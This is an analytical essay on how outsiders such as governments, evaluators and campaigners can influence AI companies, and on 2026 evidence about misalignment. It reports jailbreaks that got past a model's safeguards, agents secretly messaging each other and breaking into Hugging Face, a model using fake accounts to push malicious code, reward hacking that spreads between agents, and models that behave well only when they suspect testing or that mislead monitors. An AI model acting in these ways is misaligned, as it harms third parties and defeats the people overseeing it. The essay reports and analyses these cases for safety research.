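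*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates the trade-off between informing the public and leaking AI progress to secret projects. With full publication, the wider world would have 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, but about 38% of progress in AI capabilities would reach secret projects. If auditors worked in isolation and sent out almost nothing, only 7% would leak, but the public would learn essentially nothing. These figures are one person's rough guesses, though the trade-off itself is hard to dispute.

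A different commenter raised another weakness of secrecy. If American and Chinese officials were the only people who knew of a very efficient method, each government could run it without the other finding out. The reader who favoured secrecy conceded that this would be very bad, and estimated a 95% chance that extinction would follow within three years. The restrictions were meant mainly to delay the discovery.

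If the leading company has no safety staff, publishing its training methods has an extra benefit, because outsiders could look for dangers that nobody inside is looking for. But every competitor and every secret project would see the methods at the same time.

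## Whether outsiders can change what a company does

Shlegeris puts most of his hope in a few concerned employees, while the AI Futures Project and MIRI look to governments. In 2026, outsiders tried several ways of changing what Anthropic and OpenAI did, and the results offer some evidence on who is right. They show which steps outsiders could take alone and which needed help from inside. They don't show what would happen at a company with no safety staff, because both companies employ some.

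### The government makes Anthropic withdraw two models

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The public got Fable back on July 1, after 19 days.

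The warning also came from outside Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business offers Anthropic's models, had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The researchers needed clever prompts but no knowledge of the model's inner workings, so other outsiders could have done the same.

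Anthropic disputes that the finding justified the order. It says several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could write the same exploit code. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, so a Fable with easily removed safeguards could be a real threat to national security. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

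The government hasn't published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, and the department has often done so for chip exports to China, but never this broadly. Just Security adds that some people suspected the administration of singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. If they are right, the episode is better evidence of what a government can do to a company it dislikes than of what it would do to a dangerous company it liked.

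The order could work without anyone at Anthropic agreeing that Fable was dangerous, but Anthropic's own staff had to build the repair that got the model back on sale. They trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so it had an experienced team ready.

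A company in the no-safety-staff tier might have a team like that too, since blocking hackers doesn't require anyone to study misalignment. But if the fault had been that the model hid its goals, a better filter on users' requests wouldn't have fixed it, and the company would have had nobody to look for the cause. The government would then have had to keep the model off the market or let it return unrepaired, while the company lost sales and lobbied for its return.

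Governments would also find it harder to act on evidence of misalignment than on evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, partly so that governments know when to step in. The current proposal scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. An official can check most of this by trying the jailbreak, but has no equally simple test for a model that behaves well only while somebody is watching.

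The order was also limited. As Anthropic describes it, the government restricted access to two finished models but did not stop the company from training new ones. The order did cover Anthropic's own foreign employees, which may have slowed the company's research somewhat.

### OpenAI limits a release at the government's request

On June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this and knew who the partners were. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news". OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

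The government issued no order in this case, so the delay required the agreement of OpenAI's leaders. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and that the export controls are an implicit threat to every developer. That is plausible, but OpenAI presented the request as part of continuing talks with the government, and it might have agreed without any threat. Either way, the delay didn't depend on safety staff, because executives who cared only about staying in business could have made the same decision.

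President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but Conner thinks the order, the action against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI together amount to a licensing system. The administration reportedly completed the details of its "voluntary framework" in early August but kept them secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

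Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Conner objects to a president doing this alone and in secret, perhaps holding back one company's model while clearing a favoured rival's. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

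Secrecy also weakens outsiders who don't work for the government. The Center for AI Safety says administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Officials may know more about the leading company's models than before, while independent researchers and campaigners know less. Campaigners need evidence about the models to raise political will.

Neither intervention targeted what a company does with a model before release. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, and the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes escapes at both companies. A careless leading company could accept every condition on its releases and still let an unreleased model run its research. The compute limits that the AI Futures Project and MIRI want would apply to that research, but controls on exports or product launches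 mostly don't.

### METR's work at OpenAI and three dismissals

METR, the evaluation group that Benton joined, examined misalignment inside a company much more directly. OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, METR reported that a test OpenAI allowed had revealed gaps in the company's oversight of its internal AI agents. OpenAI later widened its monitoring.

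Outsiders found something here that the company's own staff had missed or hadn't fixed. But they needed permission to look and people who could explain the systems to them, and OpenAI needed people who could extend the monitoring afterwards. It isn't clear how much of the change METR caused, because after Hugging Face, OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to watch its agents more closely.

METR also relied on OpenAI's staff when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of that model. According to the Center for AI Safety, METR caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting misaligned behaviour, but warned that future models might hide it better. If a company had no safety staff, METR could still catch a released model cheating, but it would have much less reason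 for reassurance.

On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

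Korbak said the stated reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors. They also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

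Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. OpenAI does have secrets worth protecting, and it probably wouldn't let evaluators in if it couldn't trust its staff with them. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make outside evaluation harder, because employees who are unsure what they may tell evaluators will probably tell them less. Evaluators who depend on a small safety team also lose access if the company fires that team.

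A company with no safety staff might still invite METR to evaluate its models, perhaps to satisfy a customer or an insurer. METR would have to learn about the systems from engineers who had other work to do and had never looked for a scheming model. Even if METR wrote an excellent report, people at the company might not read it.

### The campaign against Anthropic's safety reputation

In November, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety tried to influence Anthropic through its reputation. The day before the company's shares began trading, the coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center also criticised Anthropic for dropping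 in February its unilateral commitments to pause, and for lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories included Nate Soares of MIRI, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They all condemned Anthropic, but people who disagree that much probably could not have agreed on what it should do instead. The statement contains no demand for a specific policy change, so it is hard to judge whether the campaign worked.

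The campaign didn't stop Anthropic's share sale, which went ahead on November 19 and raised more than $81 billion, the largest amount ever, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed. The record sale doesn't prove that investors ignored the campaign, since nobody knows how much Anthropic would have raised without it, and a day was very little time for anyone to change their mind.

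This kind of pressure may work better on Anthropic than on a company with no safety staff, because the signatories could compare Anthropic's conduct with its own warnings and promises. When Coxon's resignation brought similar criticism in September, the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to the City AM article *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A company without safety staff couldn't honestly give that answer, so it might be an easier target. But it might also ignore the criticism, since it would never have told customers or investors to choose it for its safety.

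### Altman and Brockman propose limits

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

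The campaign may not have prompted their proposal, which came 12 days after the statement about Anthropic. The campaign was aimed at a different company, and the idea was older. In June, Anthropic had said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, though it wouldn't pause alone. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported in October that Altman had taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on November 23 in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

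Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability *p* to each word or word fragment that actually comes next, and over *N* fragments:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments each time. Lower is better. An auditor could calculate this without help from safety staff if the company handed over the unreleased model, or at least the probabilities it produces on a test text. However, perplexity doesn't measure a model's goals. Deciding whether a company may take the next step also requires judging its safeguards, and the auditor would want competent people inside the company to help with that.

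So far this is only a proposal, and it would need the consent of every leading company. The Information's reporter thought OpenAI would soon find pacing hard, and getting all the developers to agree on it harder still. The leading company's executives have the most to lose from a limit, and if nobody there works on misalignment, they also have the least reason to think they need one. Their rivals could ask a government to impose the limit, but then it would no longer be voluntary.

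### Politicians, voters and protesters

Trump's public comments on AI changed several times in the autumn. In September, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By early November, according to Reuters, he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

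Trump's softer tone is hard to credit to campaigners or voters, because his comments don't closely follow the election result. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in a November 10 headline that the US midterm elections had favoured candidates who back AI regulation, but Trump rejected strong regulation after that. His comments are also a poor guide to what his administration does, since it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three months before he called the danger a hoax.

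Elections can also go against candidates who support AI regulation. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, lost a Democratic primary in June after political groups on both sides of the regulation debate spent heavily on the race. In a 2026 Pew survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but public worry doesn't guarantee that candidates who share it will win.

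Some residents have tried to block data centres instead. AI News Digest (2026), a short newsletter, says local opposition has stalled $130 billion worth of data centre projects this year. That figure may overstate the effect, because a stalled project may go ahead later or move elsewhere. Protesters don't need the companies' cooperation, but they can't easily single out the careless company. If they slow all companies equally, the leader keeps its lead, though everyone gets more time.

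Hiscott and Hendrycks report that people have also begun to sue AI companies over losses of control. A court can compel a company to hand over records that it would not volunteer. But lawsuits usually follow harm, so they are useful only against small failures that come before an AI takeover.

### Which levers would work without safety staff

The table lists the main ways for outsiders to influence a leading company. It includes the exportable research that Shlegeris favours, although none of these events tested it.

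| Lever | Who uses it | What it needs from the company | Who counts on it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Governments | Obedience | AI Futures Project; Barnett and Scher | Anthropic withdrew two models, one of them for 19 days |
| Asking for a limited release | Governments | Agreement from executives | The Trump administration | OpenAI delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
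| Testing released models | Researchers and other companies | A model they can use | AI Futures Project; Karnofsky | Amazon found the jailbreak that reportedly prompted the June order |
| Testing inside the company | METR and government evaluators | Access, explanations and people to make repairs | Karnofsky; Kokotajlo | METR found gaps and OpenAI later widened its monitoring |
| Whistleblowing | Regulators and journalists | An employee who notices a problem and talks | AI Futures Project; Scher and colleagues | Researchers spoke out after OpenAI fired them, for disputed reasons |
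| Exportable research | Independent and rival researchers | Somebody to adopt it | Shlegeris | No test |
| Public criticism | Campaigners and former staff | A reputation it wants to protect | Center for AI Safety | Over 1,000 people signed, and Anthropic's share sale went ahead |
| Agreed limits | Rival companies | Consent from executives | Altman and Brockman; Karnofsky in his early work | Proposals only |
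| Elections | Voters and campaigners | Obedience to any law that follows | AI Futures Project | Midterms reportedly favoured supporters of regulation |
| Data centre protests | Local residents | Nothing | No plan described above | Opponents reportedly stalled $130 billion of projects |

Governments and protesters keep most of their power to stop a company that has no safety staff. Outsiders' main loss is the power to find hidden problems and get them repaired. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators have a 60% chance of finding a dangerous fault when safety staff help them, the government acts on half of what they find, and the staff can repair 80% of the faults it acts on. The chance that a fault gets repaired is then 24% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8).

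Suppose that without safety staff, the evaluators find 30% of faults and the company can repair only 20% of those the government acts on. The chance that a fault is repaired then falls to 3% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2), an eighth of what it was. The government would still block the model in 15% of cases (0.3 × 0.5), half as often as before, so on these numbers losing the staff reduces repairs far more than blocks.

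Shlegeris is right that outsiders have a hard time making a careless company's AI safer if nobody inside will help, and nothing in 2026 suggests otherwise. The AI Futures Project and MIRI are also right that a government can stop a product launch without that help. But 19 days is far shorter than the years Kokotajlo thinks alignment may need. If a company can't repair its model, the government would have to either hold firm for much longer, with growing harm to customers and to its own standing against China, or make the company hire people who can do the work.

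The government could try to supply the missing expertise itself, but it now gets much of that expertise from the companies. Anthropic, for example, has promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators, lend them computing power, and tell officials about serious jailbreaks. A company without safety staff could easily lend as much computing power. It could also send engineers, but the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would need its own misalignment specialists to know what to ask them.

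## How dangerous AI built without safety staff would be

People who expect humanity to survive a careless leading company are mostly counting on ordinary training to give AI systems harmless goals, while Kokotajlo and MIRI's researchers expect uncorrected training to go wrong. Both sides can cite experiments and incidents from 2026. None involved a system capable of a takeover, and the two companies whose models caused the incidents both employ safety staff.

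### A model that learned to please its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the closest look at a model without safety training. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examines four versions of OpenAI's o3. The versions come from different stages of a reinforcement learning run, in which the model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

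The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what people want or what the grader rewards. Behaviour alone rarely shows which, because graders usually reward what people want. So they changed what the model believed by training one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish only by using it.

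| Stage of training | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 points late in training. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports, and in trivial choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. The results changed much less during training when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

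Rewarding the right things may not be enough to make a model honest. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, but this good behaviour depends on the model expecting someone to check. Højmark and colleagues explain that more training may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks, leaving the training nothing to penalise. A company without safety staff would see a model that passes its tests.

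The study doesn't measure what safety staff add, because it has no matching version of o3 with safety training. It covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on two of the four main sets of tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training a good deal before the method worked, and a stronger model might notice that its beliefs were planted.

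Wanting a grader's approval is different from wanting power. A system that cares only about its score on the current task has little reason to plan years ahead. It might still try to seize control of whatever produces the score. The researchers mention this as an extreme case, but they didn't observe o3 attempting anything on that scale.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also earn a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that rewarded this. They measured how much each model's beliefs about the grader affected a matter of coding style. The average effect rose from 33 to 86 points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. So if a company leaves exercises in its training data that a model can pass only by cheating, the damage may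 extend beyond those exercises.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools, learn to cheat from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and registered each one's design and predictions in advance. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told them not to use tricks to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

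Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-5.6 called Luna. These figures for it come from several experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |

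A seemingly harmless instruction could start the cheating. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with no earlier work to copy cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had marked as accepted, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

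In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

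These were released models, most of them from companies that do safety training. A company that tested Luna one agent at a time would have found little cheating. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. That would support Shlegeris's view that careful developers can fix a lot. However, Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

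Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. An agent that copies a teammate's shortcut isn't conspiring. But groups of agents can behave much worse than their members do alone, which is worrying for takeover because a company that automates its research will run very large groups.

### The Hugging Face incident

Agents at OpenAI influenced one another in a similar way before the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages during training in May. They also reached the internet without permission. In early July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the software the agents used, which happened to erase the messages. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and over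 the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to a hacking test.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the week OpenAI had asked them to cover, July 7 to 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the incident involved about 1,200 agents. Within four hours, the agents found a cheat that worked on every task in the test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. According to OpenAI, much of this effort was pointless because the agents believed the grader would check how they had found each answer, and the version OpenAI was using didn't.

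So the agents went to great lengths to please a grader they had misunderstood, which fits the o3 results. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training rewarded some of the cheating. The test also gave agents no good option when they couldn't solve a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

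One agent hesitated to attack a real company, then carried on after another agent posted "GO", as if that were permission. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others set aside their own tasks to collect access and information that might be useful to the group. That last behaviour is the hardest to reconcile with the hopeful view, because it looks a little like seeking power. But the group's efforts still seem to have served the test. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Hugging Face was puzzled that the attacker wanted cybersecurity data instead of money.

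OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards from its public products to this internal test. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could make them more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure. It also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI evaluated both safeguards after it knew what had gone wrong, so they may work less well against a new kind of failure.

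A hundredfold reduction supports the hope that commercial safeguards could do the work of safety staff. But the company switched these safeguards off internally, where no customer would have noticed, and a company without safety staff could easily do the same.

OpenAI also missed early signs. One of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with the problem in July didn't understand what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. Employing safety staff didn't prevent this, because the information had to reach someone who understood it and had the authority to stop the test.

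### An attack on a real software project

That same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, was testing the model's hacking ability. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

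AISI ran the task 122 times with several models and counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, the usual safeguards against hacking were off, and Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error had left the tasks with no apparent solution.

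In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into its notes, indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer, if they asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked just as often. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

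Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even though they said when asked directly that attacking would do harm. A company that checks its models mainly by questioning them could easily be misled. Mythos 5 also tended to give poor reasons for believing its target was simulated. Such reasoning can mislead monitors too. In a separate incident Anthropic had analysed earlier, its own monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

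The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all. Anthropic may have fixed much of the problem in its newer models, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 was also more likely to suspect that someone was testing its alignment, which they think may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing is responsible. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because the model suspected a simulation too often for the results to mean much. If stronger models keep getting better at spotting tests, good results will become less informative as they become more important.

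### Whether visible failures make AI safer

The hopeful interpretation is that these failures happened early, did limited damage and led to repairs. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company's first search of about 141,000 test records found three break-ins by Claude models but missed a fourth, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

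But a company in the no-safety-staff tier would have trouble making many of these repairs. It would still have a security team, and a complaint from Hugging Face would get its attention. It could close the holes in its network and switch on its product safeguards during internal tests. But it would probably respond at first as OpenAI did in early July, when the staff rebuilt the software and restarted the tests without understanding why the agents had misused it. Somebody had to search the training records to learn that training had rewarded the cheating.

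A poorly designed fix could also make the problem worse. Vaid cites earlier research in which developers penalised models for revealing in their written reasoning that they planned to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it. A company might well make this mistake if it wants complaints to stop and has nobody asking what a model has really learned.

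For the tier of companies with no safety staff, the evidence seems to favour the more pessimistic interpretation. Visible failures help if someone can find their causes, or if they cause enough alarm that the company hires people who can, which takes it out of the tier.

### From experiments to takeover odds

None of these results can be converted into a probability of takeover. The 87%, 94% and 21% figures show how often particular models broke rules in situations that made rule-breaking tempting. To take over, a system would also need aims that last beyond its current task, enough ability to defeat the people and other AI systems trying to stop it, and an opportunity. The studies provide a little evidence about aims and almost none about ability or opportunity.

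They can still shift an estimate. Suppose the worry is that uncorrected training will give very capable systems goals they would take over the world to pursue. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster updates on a result like this:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the worry is right ÷ chance of the result if it is wrong)

Forecasters who think the o3 result is twice as likely if the worry is right as if it is wrong should double their odds that it is right. The table shows this update for three invented forecasters, and the update they would make if they treated the o3 study, Vaid's experiments and the two incidents as four independent results of the same strength.

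| Belief in the worry before | After one result | After four independent results |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 50% | 67% | 94% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

The last column is almost certainly too pessimistic, because the four results overlap. In all of them, models broke rules to complete a task or pass a check, so someone who had learned of one should have been less surprised by the others. The factor of two is also a guess. Barak expects current models to cheat at tasks without secretly working towards anything else. A forecaster who agrees could say that the results were just as likely if the worry is wrong, in which case their odds shouldn't change.

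The resulting estimate covers only the chance that the system has dangerous goals. The forecaster still has to estimate whether such a system would achieve them, and nothing in 2026 tested that.

Companies with safety staff face the same difficulty when they assess their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in the models covered, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests. But it lists two limitations: models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Both are bigger problems for a forecast about far stronger systems that nobody has built yet.

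### What would change people's minds

The most useful missing experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with safety training and once with only the corrections that customers demand, and compare the two on long tasks that don't look like tests. The difference would directly measure what some of the safety work achieves, at least for models of that strength. AI companies could do this with their best models, and outsiders with smaller ones.

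Karnofsky and Barak should worry more if models without safety training collected money or access that their current tasks didn't require, or pursued a hidden aim across tasks. The agents that worked for the group instead of on their own tasks are some evidence of such behavior, but a clear case outside a hacking test, with no score to gain, would be much stronger evidence.

Kokotajlo should become less worried if several companies found that a model's desire to please its grader stopped growing with further training, or if researchers could show from a model's internal workings that it behaved well when it didn't suspect it was being tested. MIRI's researchers would be harder to persuade, since they think a superintelligence could fail in ways that weaker systems don't. A reliable method for identifying a model's goals would probably persuade them more than any number of good test results.

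Shlegeris's case for a small safety team depends on whether measures that take little effort also work against failures they weren't designed for. The hundredfold reduction at OpenAI is encouraging, but OpenAI measured it on the same hacking test that had already gone wrong. If the same safeguards also prevented most of the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks, or attacks like the one by Mythos 5, ten people who could get them implemented would be very valuable, but a team that small would soon fall behind if each new failure needed its own repair.
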